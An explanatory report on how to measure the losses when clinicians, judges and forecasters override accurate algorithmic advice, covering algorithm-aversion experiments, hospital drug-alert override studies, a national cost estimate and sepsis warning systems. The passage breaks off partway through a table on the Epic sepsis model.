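# What is lost when clinicians, judges and forecasters discount accurate algorithmic advice

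## What counts as a loss from ignored advice, and how it is measured

A decision aid is an alert, score, forecast or model output given to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a hospital computer warns that two drugs interact, but the doctor can still prescribe them. A statistical model forecasts next month's sales of a shampoo, but the planner can enter a different number. An override is a decision that departs from the aid's advice.

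Experts often override algorithmic advice, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s that simple statistical rules predict about as well as experts do, or better. If both are true, some overrides reduce accuracy. Underuse means giving an aid less weight than its accuracy warrants, which makes decisions worse. The opposite failing, automation bias, is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Raising users' trust is the obvious remedy for underuse, but it can increase automation bias. The case for raising trust therefore depends on how large the losses from underuse are, and published studies calculate those losses in quite different ways.

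### Four outcomes and a worked example

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on pricing used cars, uses four labels from earlier work for these combinations, listed in the table below. A detrimental override is rejecting correct advice, a corrective override is rejecting wrong advice, and a detrimental adherence is following wrong advice.

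| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (850) | correct adherence: 595 | detrimental override: 255 |
| Advice is wrong (150) | detrimental adherence: 60 | corrective override: 90 |

In an invented case, an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 850 of them right. Its user rejects 30% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which produces 255 detrimental overrides and 60 detrimental adherences, or 315 errors. Following all the advice would have produced 150. Accuracy drops from 85% to 68.5%, even though the user has some skill and is twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Because right advice outnumbers wrong advice by 17 to 3, the 255 needless rejections outnumber the 90 useful ones.

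Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the rate at which the user rejects right advice, and *w* the rate at which the user rejects wrong advice. Compared with following all the advice, overriding adds *a* × *r* errors per case and removes (1 − *a*) × *w*, so it reduces total errors only if *w*/*r* is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an aid that is right 85% of the time, that threshold is about 5.7, and the user in the example has a ratio of 2. Even a user who rejected all the wrong advice would have to reject less than 18% of the right advice to make fewer errors than by following everything. If the aid were right only 60% of the time, the threshold would fall to 1.5, and the example user's rejection rates would prevent 60 errors per thousand cases.

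*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little on advice from the loss from failing to tell good signals from bad. In the example, following all the advice would reduce the errors from 315 to 150. Eliminating the remaining 150 would require a better aid or a better ability to recognize bad advice. Greater trust alone would reduce the 255 errors from rejecting correct advice but increase the 60 from following wrong advice.

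The example assumes that rejecting right advice always produces an error and that rejecting wrong advice never does. Both assumptions hold when a question has only two possible answers, but either can fail when there are more. A doctor who rejects the recommended antibiotic may pick another that works just as well, in which case 255 is too high. One who rejects a wrong diagnosis may settle on a different wrong diagnosis. If that happened in half of the 90 corrective overrides, the total would rise from 315 errors to 360.

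*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 low-confidence items. The AI model got 46 of them right. With one form of assistance, people adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013, though the paper dates from the late 1980s) gives an example in which a user with an aid does worse than either would alone. The aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, 60%. The user accepts half of the advice without being able to tell good from bad, and has less time left after each rejection, so accuracy on those cases falls to 40%. Together they are right 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55% of the time. If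 the user instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, they are right 66% of the time, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the aid alone. The 55% depends heavily on the assumed time penalty. Without it, the undiscriminating user would be right 65% of the time, still below the aid's 70%. This supports the paper's general point that choosing among an aid's suggestions does little good without some ability to spot the bad ones.

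Whether a decision counts as "right" also depends on the measure used. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, who worked with a risk score. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred onward. By using their own judgment, the screeners narrowed it to 9%. An analyst who scored every departure from the algorithm as an error would count those decisions as losses. A count of errors also gives a missed stroke the same weight as an unnecessary scan.

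### Why an override rate measures no harm

Many field studies report only the share of advice that users rejected. In the worked example that share is 34.5%. At that same rate, total errors could range from 195, if the 345 rejections included all 150 pieces of wrong advice, to 495, if they included none.

Both totals are worse than 150, which follows from a general rule. If the two assumptions above hold and users override the aid more than twice as often as it errs, they must be losing accuracy overall, however well they choose what to override. Below that threshold, you cannot tell from the override rate alone whether they are losing accuracy. Applying the rule also requires knowing the aid's error rate, which is often high for alerts. If an alarm has a positive predictive value of 10%, only one warning in ten is right, so a user who dismisses 90% of its warnings may be making no mistakes.

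Total accuracy has the opposite problem, because it measures the damage but doesn't identify the cause. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared three ways of presenting an AI's recommendations. With one, participants seemed to override fewer of the wrong recommendations, yet accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three because opposite effects cancelled out. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave 240 people price advice that was right 75% of the time. When the display also showed that the photographs and specifications supported the same conclusion, people followed the advice more often but got no better at telling good advice from bad. When advice is right that often, following it more will usually raise accuracy by itself.

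*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matched the advice. A doctor who "accepts" a warning may have planned the same action anyway. Laboratory researchers therefore tend to ask for a decision, show the advice and ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this procedure in 20. Hospital and court records seldom include the decision a person made before seeing the advice.

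A separate unassisted group can provide an estimate of how people would have decided without advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit. It counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. By that count, the gains from adopting correct recommendations were larger than the losses from adopting wrong ones.

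Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither rate measures whether agreeing or switching was a good decision. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, so evidence about doctors, judges and professional forecasters has to come mostly from the field, where the right answer is harder to establish.

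### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

To fill in the table with real counts, researchers have to work out what would have happened if the person had decided otherwise. They have five main ways to do this.

The weakest measure is expert review of overrides, in which specialists read the files behind a sample of rejected alerts and judge whether each rejection was justified. It is inexpensive and separates detrimental overrides from corrective ones. But the verdict is an opinion about a decision and may have little to do with whether anyone came to harm. Reviewers who know how the case ended can be biased by hindsight. They also lack facts that the decision-maker knew and the aid did not, such as a patient's remark that never reached the chart. And a review restricted to overrides can't find detrimental adherences, so it can't show whether users would do better by complying more.

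One way to measure the loss is to compare real outcomes, such as deaths, injuries or missed sales, after advice was followed and after it was rejected. This comparison can be confounded, meaning that a third factor influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, overriding warnings will look safe if doctors do it mainly for patients who are plainly well, and deadly if they do it mainly for patients who are already dying. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records, which often omit the reason for an override.

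To simulate full compliance, an analyst takes past cases, assumes that everyone followed the algorithm's advice, and counts the errors that would have resulted. For pure forecasts, this is about as good as a trial. A forecaster's prediction doesn't affect whether it rains, so the analyst can score the model and the human on the same days. The simulation is less reliable when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed, because the analyst then knows the outcomes only of cases that were decided one way, a problem called selective labels.

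Suppose a model rates 100 defendants as safe to release, and a judge releases 60 and detains 40. Six of the 60, or 10%, commit misconduct. A simulation that releases everybody will probably apply the same rate to the other 40 and add four cases. If the judge detained them because of threats in court that were not recorded in any file, the true number might be 12. The same problem arises in medicine, because test results exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Economists studying bail have partly solved this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

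That comparison is a natural experiment, in which chance or an administrative accident assigns cases almost at random. Cases may reach strict or lenient decision-makers by rota, or two nearly identical patients may fall on opposite sides of an alert's threshold. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child-welfare hotline where some of the displayed risk scores were wrong. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval, which is good evidence that people use overrides to correct errors outside a laboratory. Such studies mislead when the assignment wasn't random, or when something else changed at the same threshold. Their results also apply only to the cases affected by the accident, which tend to be borderline.

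Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence because random assignment removes confounding. But they usually randomise whether people see the advice, and those who see it are free to ignore it. If outcomes don't improve, the advice may have been useless, or it may have been excellent but ignored, and researchers can tell which only if they have a record of each decision. The cleanest test would add a group in which the advice takes effect automatically, but few hospitals or courts would agree to that.

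Lee and colleagues ran a trial in the admissions office of a selective US university. They built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each applicant. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. This estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is also consistent with an effect of about one point, which is not trivial when the overall admission rate is 5.44%. The trial measured how the scores affected decisions, but it can't settle whether officers underused them, because the models predicted the office's own past decisions and there is no established correct answer about whom a university should admit.

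### Three losses under one name

Suppose someone calculates that a model would have caught 100 heart attacks that a hospital's doctors missed. The misses were overrides only if the doctors saw the model's warnings and dismissed them, and greater trust in the model is the remedy only in that case. If the hospital had the model but the warnings never reached a screen, the failure was in installation or workflow. If nobody had the model at the time and a researcher ran it on old records years later, the comparison shows only that the doctors were less accurate than the model. That is a reason to build an aid, but it isn't evidence about how people would treat one.

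The gap in accuracy between a person and a model can also understate or overstate how much the person would gain from using the model as an aid. It can understate the gain because the two may err on different cases. Lehner and colleagues calculate that if an aid with a 70% hit rate and a user with a 60% hit rate err independently, at least one of them is right 88% of the time. But people rarely achieve that potential accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

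### Where the claim about rules and experts comes from

The belief that experts lose accuracy by overriding algorithms rests mostly on studies comparing people with models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that statistical rules did better than human judgment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, compares the clinical method, in which a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, with the mechanical method, in which an equation or other fixed procedure combines them. Across 136 studies, Grove and Meehl judged the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one.

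*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most of the remaining studies were near ties, and clear wins for the clinicians were uncommon. This result is solid, but more modest than the frequent summary that algorithms consistently beat people. It also leaves open what clinicians do when they are given a formula's prediction.

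### Why people discount algorithms, and when they don't

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people reject the better forecaster. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants, partly in a university laboratory and partly online. Participants predicted business students' performance from their application data in three studies, and ranked US states by airline passengers in the other two. Some participants first saw a series of a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one study were a stranger's.

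People made more error than the model throughout, by 15–29% in forecasts about the students and 90–97% in forecasts about the airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 people who watched both the model and the human, 83% saw the model do better, but as a group they were still reluctant to bet on it. Seeing the human make larger mistakes did not reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human in the same way. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

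That 40 cents is a very clean measurement of underuse, because every forecast has a true answer that can be checked whichever choice the participant makes. However, the participants were not experts, and each made a single choice for all the forecasts that counted. A doctor may reject a single warning for a reason specific to that patient, and the experiment did not allow for such reasons.

Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported nearly the reverse. In six experiments lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They did so when estimating from a picture and when forecasting the popularity of songs or who would be attracted to whom. Differences in study design help reconcile the two findings. Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch the algorithm fail and mostly offered them their own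 judgment as the alternative, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with another adviser. More recently, *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided in a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others did not.

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, and also when they had expertise in forecasting. Both conditions apply to a doctor or a demand planner who overrides an aid. The professionals in the study, who regularly made forecasts for work, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

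## Overridden drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospital doctors reject most of the drug-safety alerts they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from hospitals and clinics and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Unlike a warning that a patient is deteriorating, a drug-safety alert appears while the doctor is writing a particular order. The records therefore usually show what the doctor did next and whether the patient received the drug, but it is much harder to establish which overrides harmed anyone.

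### How an alert fires

When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and a set of rules, which hospitals often buy from a specialist company. A drug-allergy alert fires if the record lists an allergy to an ingredient in the drug. An interaction alert fires if the patient already has an order for a drug that combines badly with the new one. Other alerts warn of doses above a set maximum, drugs unsuitable for older patients, and drugs that are risky when the kidneys work poorly.

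The alert interrupts the order, and the doctor can cancel the prescription, change it or override the alert. Many alerts are "soft stops", warnings that the user can dismiss (Grissinger, 2015, *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*). A hard stop blocks the order. Much of the research comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital, a teaching hospital in Boston. Doctors there could override an alert without explanation or pick one of six reasons, such as "Will monitor" or "Patient tolerated before" (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018, *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*).

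Many alerts are wrong because the patient's record is misleading, and overriding one of these is a corrective override. If a patient once reacted to a pill combining oxycodone and paracetamol, the record may list an allergy to the combination, so an alert fires when a doctor orders paracetamol alone. When a doctor replaces one blood thinner with another, the software may treat both as active and warn of a dangerous combination.

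Other overrides harm patients. In one report in Grissinger's collection, a patient's record listed an allergy to heparin. A doctor ordered enoxaparin, a related drug, and dismissed the alert, saying the allergy wasn't real. By the next morning the patient's platelets, which help blood to clot, had fallen dangerously low. But only two of the 583 reported errors involving overrides in Pennsylvania harmed the patient. However, staff chose which errors to report, and 77% of the reports concerned drug-dispensing cabinets, where "override" means taking out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

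### The study in six Boston intensive care units

The most detailed evidence on harm comes from a prospective study, led by the pharmacist Adrian Wong, in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital from July 2016 to April 2017. Prescribers saw 24,231 alerts of the five types above and overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers examined 2,448 of these overrides, focusing on frequent and clinically important kinds of alert. Two pharmacists judged each override against criteria set in advance, and agreed 92.1% of the time before discussing their differences. They judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

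Reviewers then checked the patients who received the drug for adverse drug events, meaning injuries caused by a medicine, without knowing whether the pharmacists had approved the override. The study reported 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and the severity of organ failure, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

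If 18.4% of the 2,448 overrides were inappropriate, that is about 450 overrides. At 16.5 events per 100, about 74 events would follow, compared with 12 at the lower rate of 2.74 per 100, so the estimated loss is about 62 additional events. This assumes that every order reached a patient, that the two groups of patients were otherwise at equal risk, and that heeding the alerts would have reduced the risk to the lower rate.

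But the study found only 56 events across both kinds of override, so an excess of 62 is impossible. One reason for the discrepancy is that only 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides led to the patient receiving the drug. Another reason can be seen in the published rates for each alert type, which Poly and colleagues list.

| Alert type | Overrides studied | Judged appropriate | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
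|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 277 | 83.4% | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 1,806 | 82.0% | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 41 | 43.9% | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 21 | 14.3% | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 303 | 87.5% | 30.8 | 0 |
| Plain average of the five | | | 16.5 | 2.74 |

The headline rates match the unweighted averages of the five alert types, which give 21 overrides for older patients the same weight as 1,806 for drug interactions. The kidney rate of 30.8 raises the average, although it is based on at most 38 inappropriate overrides.

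A better estimate uses the 56 events and the odds ratio. If patients were equally likely to receive the drug after either kind of override, about 300 of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, and about 31 of the 56 events followed them. Five or six of those would have happened anyway at the lower rate seen after appropriate overrides, which leaves an excess of about 26, or roughly one for every 94 overrides in the study. This is less than half the first estimate, and it still assumes the overrides caused the difference.

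### How serious the events were

Only four of the 56 events were definite, meaning that nothing except the drug could have caused them. Three of those four followed alerts that matched the prescribed drug to a recorded allergy. The other 52 were potential events, which might have had another cause. For example, if a patient in intensive care becomes confused after taking a sedative, the cause may be the sedative or the illness.

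The researchers also counted a long QT interval as an event. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, and doctors read it from an electrocardiogram. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but most patients with one come to no harm from it. At least 36 of the 56 events were long QT intervals, so the researchers recorded many more warning signs than injuries.

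Some of the sixfold difference in QT events may reflect the patients' starting risk. When the pharmacists judged an override, they considered, among other things, the patient's QT interval before the drugs named in the alert. Patients who already had a long interval were therefore more likely to have an override classed as inappropriate, and also more likely to exceed the 500-millisecond limit that counted as an event. The statistical adjustment covered age, sex and organ failure but not this earlier reading.

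In the one life-threatening event, a doctor overrode an interaction alert for trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, in a patient taking an HIV drug who had also started an antipsychotic for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The patient's QT interval had already been above the limit on admission, at 535 milliseconds. The override may have contributed, and the reviewers classed the event as potential, but the record can't show whether the patient would have survived without trazodone.

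Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care. This is weak evidence of harm, since patients who stay longer are usually sicker and receive more drugs.

### What reviewers mean by "appropriate"

All of these estimates depend on where reviewers draw the line between appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another, but that only shows they applied their criteria consistently.

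The 0% comes from Rehr and colleagues, who studied the same six units in 2016, during some of the same months as the larger study. They looked at the 268 overrides, out of 26,501, for which the prescriber had chosen "Inaccurate warning" as the reason. They reviewed 93 of these and judged 66% appropriate, but none of the 15 that involved drug interactions. They counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination could harm the patient, however rarely, and by that standard almost no interaction alert can be wrong. Reviewers in the larger study judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate, but their sample wasn't limited to warnings that prescribers had called inaccurate.

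Overrides that reviewers judge appropriate can also end in preventable harm, because some may be safe only with follow-up, such as a blood test. Grissinger cites a study of primary-care practices in which reviewers approved 68.2% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts. In many of these, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but only 35.5% of those doctors did so.

### Other studies of harm

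A second study in the same Boston units suggests that after many inappropriate overrides, the patient never receives the drug. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, examined alerts about high doses, which prescribers overrode 93.0% of the time. Reviewers judged 159 of 1,418 overrides inappropriate and the rest appropriate. Patients received the drug after only 12.6% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 62.9% of the appropriate ones, perhaps because a pharmacist or nurse noticed the mistake or the doctor cancelled the order.

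As a result, only 20 inappropriate overrides could have hurt anyone, and one event followed them. Ten events followed the 791 appropriate overrides that led to treatment. Wong and colleagues report these as rates of 5.0 and 1.3 per 100 and call the difference statistically significant (p < 0.001). But Fisher's exact test, the method named in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.24 on those counts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If clinicians had heeded every alert that the reviewers thought they should have, they would have prevented one event at most.

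An earlier review at the hospital, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), covered more than 47,000 overrides, but the reviewers checked only a sample. They found seven adverse drug events among 366 overrides after which the patient received the drug, or about 1.9 per 100. Events were again more likely after inappropriate overrides, but seven events are too few to estimate how much more likely.

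Outside intensive care, reviewers have judged overrides less favourably. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. The proportion judged appropriate was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts but only 2.2% for alerts about kidney function. Doctors therefore overrode many alerts they should have followed, though the study did not count resulting injuries.

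The override rate for kidney alerts is a poor measure of whether the overrides were appropriate. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a study of a new records system in which users overrode every kidney alert. Some adverse drug events followed, so a few of the alerts may have deserved attention. In the six intensive care units, prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, but reviewers approved 87.5% of the overrides they examined. Many of these alerts concerned routine doses of potassium or magnesium, or patients whose kidneys were already recovering.

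In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts, but reviewers approved only 29.4% of a sample of those overrides. If the samples were representative, doctors wrongly overrode about 55 of every 100 kidney alerts among outpatients, compared with about 12 of every 100 in intensive care, even though the overall override rate was higher there.

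### Alert fatigue and reasonable dismissal

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many that don't matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that the 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts each overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 overrode 70% on average. However, doctors who often prescribe the drugs that trigger these alerts may also know better when the drugs are safe.

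Many drug alerts have a low positive predictive value, so a high override rate can also be sensible. If the doctors in the six-unit study had followed all 2,448 alerts, they would have changed 1,998 orders that the pharmacists thought were fine to correct 450 that weren't. A needless change can delay treatment or replace a good drug with a worse one. Doctors would have changed about 94 orders to prevent each event, by the estimate above, and the event would usually have been a long QT interval. The ratio may be even higher among outpatients. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009), in *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, estimated that preventing one adverse drug event took more than 300 alerts.

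In 2015 the Boston hospital replaced its own system, whose alerts staff had refined over many years, with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Poly and colleagues' review includes a study from each period. Prescribers in intensive care overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts under the old system and 97.1% under the new one. Reviewers approved 27% of the overrides in the earlier study and 87.5% in the later one. About half of the kidney overrides in the later study involved warnings about routine potassium and magnesium orders, which the old system had not given. Doctors overrode more alerts largely because more of them were useless, although the comparison is rough, since the two studies did not examine exactly the same kinds of alert.

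Doctors in the six-unit study overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. Reviewers judged 18 of those 21 overrides inappropriate, but so few overrides could account for only a small part of the total loss.

Reviews of overrides alone can't show whether doctors override alerts out of fatigue or good judgment, because they don't count the correct alerts that doctors accepted. Filtering out bad alerts would help in either case. In the high-dose study, 429 overrides concerned drugs given by continuous infusion, and reviewers judged all but three appropriate. Removing those alerts would spare doctors 426 useless interruptions but also remove three useful ones. The share of overrides judged inappropriate would rise from 11% to 16%, even though there would be three fewer inappropriate overrides. A hospital that judged its alerts by that percentage would wrongly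 conclude that filtering had made its doctors more careless.

Rehr and colleagues judged that 40 of the 48 allergy-alert overrides they reviewed were appropriate, 30 of them because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Staff seldom corrected the allergy list afterwards, so the same false warning could appear again at the next order. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* therefore uses records of drugs patients have tolerated to find alerts that could safely be removed.

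### The national cost estimate

*The national cost of adverse drug events resulting from inappropriate medication-related alert overrides* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2018) estimates what inappropriate overrides cost US hospitals in a year. The study started with 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who had 1,639,294 medication orders, or about 40 each. It used three regression models, with inputs from medical literature, to extend the hospital's figures to all 29.7 million adult discharges in the US in 2014. The table shows the steps of the calculation, using the basic model from the fourth row on. The last column shows each figure divided by the one above it.

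| Step | Estimate | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult discharges | 29.7 million | |
| Medication orders | 1.02–1.07 billion | 34–36 per discharge |
| Alerts | 75.1–78.8 million | about 7.4 per 100 orders |
| Inappropriate overrides | 5.5 million | 7.0 per 100 alerts |
| Adverse drug events | 196,600 | 3.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides |
| Treatment cost | $871 million–$1.8 billion | $4,430–$9,160 per event |

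Across all discharges, this is about one event per 150 patients and $29 to $61 per patient. Slight and colleagues also estimated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours responding to the alerts, at a cost of $16.9 million. This works out to eight seconds per alert. They call their cost range cautious because it excludes lawsuits and the cost of injuries to the patients themselves.

The three models' results differ by only about 5%, so nearly all of the published range comes from using two different costs per event, one about twice the other. The range doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the earlier steps, which is larger.

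Alert rates depend heavily on the software. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts per 100 inpatient drug orders, more than 40 times the rate in the US estimate. Harm need not rise in proportion, since many of the extra alerts may be false. The share of alerts that doctors wrongly override also varies. Nanji and colleagues' figures imply about 29 wrong overrides per 100 alerts, and using 29 instead of 7 would quadruple the total.

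The total depends most on the number of events per inappropriate override. In the high-dose study, there was one event among 159 inappropriate overrides, or 0.6 per 100, largely because so few of the orders reached patients. The six-unit study implies about 7 per 100. Replacing only the 3.6 rate with these two gives a range of 35,000 to 385,000 events a year, at a cost of $150 million to $3.5 billion. Both rates come from intensive care units in a single hospital, and the lower one is based on one patient.

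## Sepsis and kidney-injury warnings that went unanswered

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* puts US adult hospitalisations for sepsis at 1.7 million a year and cites research linking each hour of delayed treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A patient could therefore die if a sepsis warning goes unanswered, whereas most of the harm that followed overridden drug alerts was an abnormal heart tracing. Early sepsis is hard to recognise because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes.

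The simplest warning systems count danger signs. The qSOFA score gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and software built on it sends an alert at two points. Newer systems use machine-learning models, trained on past patients' records, to combine vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses into a risk score. They update the score as new data arrive and send an alert when it passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms.

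### Prompt and slow responses to TREWS

The largest estimate of the harm from unanswered warnings comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed its use in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had started antibiotics.

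A clinician who opened an alert could confirm it, recording that they suspected sepsis, or dismiss it. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts clinicians confirmed later, dismissed or never answered. After adjusting for presentation and severity of illness, they found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). That was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14.3% in that group and 17.6% in the other.

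If the slow response caused the whole difference, a prompt one would have prevented 33 deaths among every 1,000 patients with sepsis whose alerts went unconfirmed for three hours. But nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, partly from what they saw at the bedside, which may also have predicted who would die. Some later accounts still present the result as causal. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, describes the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

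When a patient with sepsis has a high fever, low blood pressure and an obvious source of infection, doctors tend to confirm the alert quickly, and would probably have started treatment quickly without it. An elderly patient who has no fever and is merely drowsy may wait longer, and may also be more likely to die however soon treatment starts. A patient with advanced cancer may have agreed with the doctor not to pursue aggressive treatment. Staff who are too busy to answer an alert may also be too busy to notice other problems.

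Confounding can also make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is, because doctors respond fastest to patients who look close to death. Adjusting for severity and leaving out patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert fired help with confounding in both directions. Neither step can remove differences that the records don't capture, such as how ill a patient looked or whether the doctor was already about to order antibiotics.

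An invented example shows how large a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain the entire published gap. Suppose that some patients have a poor prognosis that the records miss, and that 44% of them die, compared with 11% of everyone else. If they make up 10% of the promptly confirmed group and 20% of the other group, the death rates will be 14.3% and 17.6%, which reproduces the gap even though promptness has no effect in the example. That imbalance is substantial, so confounding may well not explain everything, but it isn't far-fetched when doctors judged that one group had sepsis and were unsure about the other.

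Among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, the difference in mortality was 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.3). We would expect a larger difference in this group if prompt treatment saves lives, since the sickest patients have the most to gain. However, hidden differences in prognosis could also produce a larger gap among sicker patients, and the interval includes the overall figure of 3.3.

The analysis also left out the effects of false alarms, because it included only patients who turned out to have sepsis. In a companion paper, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of all TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. They were presumably right to dismiss many of the others. We therefore can't tell from the 3.3-point gap whether clinicians would have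 done better by confirming every alert.

### The Epic sepsis model

Clinicians had better reason to ignore warnings from the sepsis model supplied by Epic, which sells electronic health records. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In 2021 researchers at the university published an independent test of the first version, using 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre in 2018 and 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

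| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations with sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of all hospitalisations |
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 | 18% of all hospitalisations |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases the model caught | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Cases caught in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 | 7% of sepsis cases |

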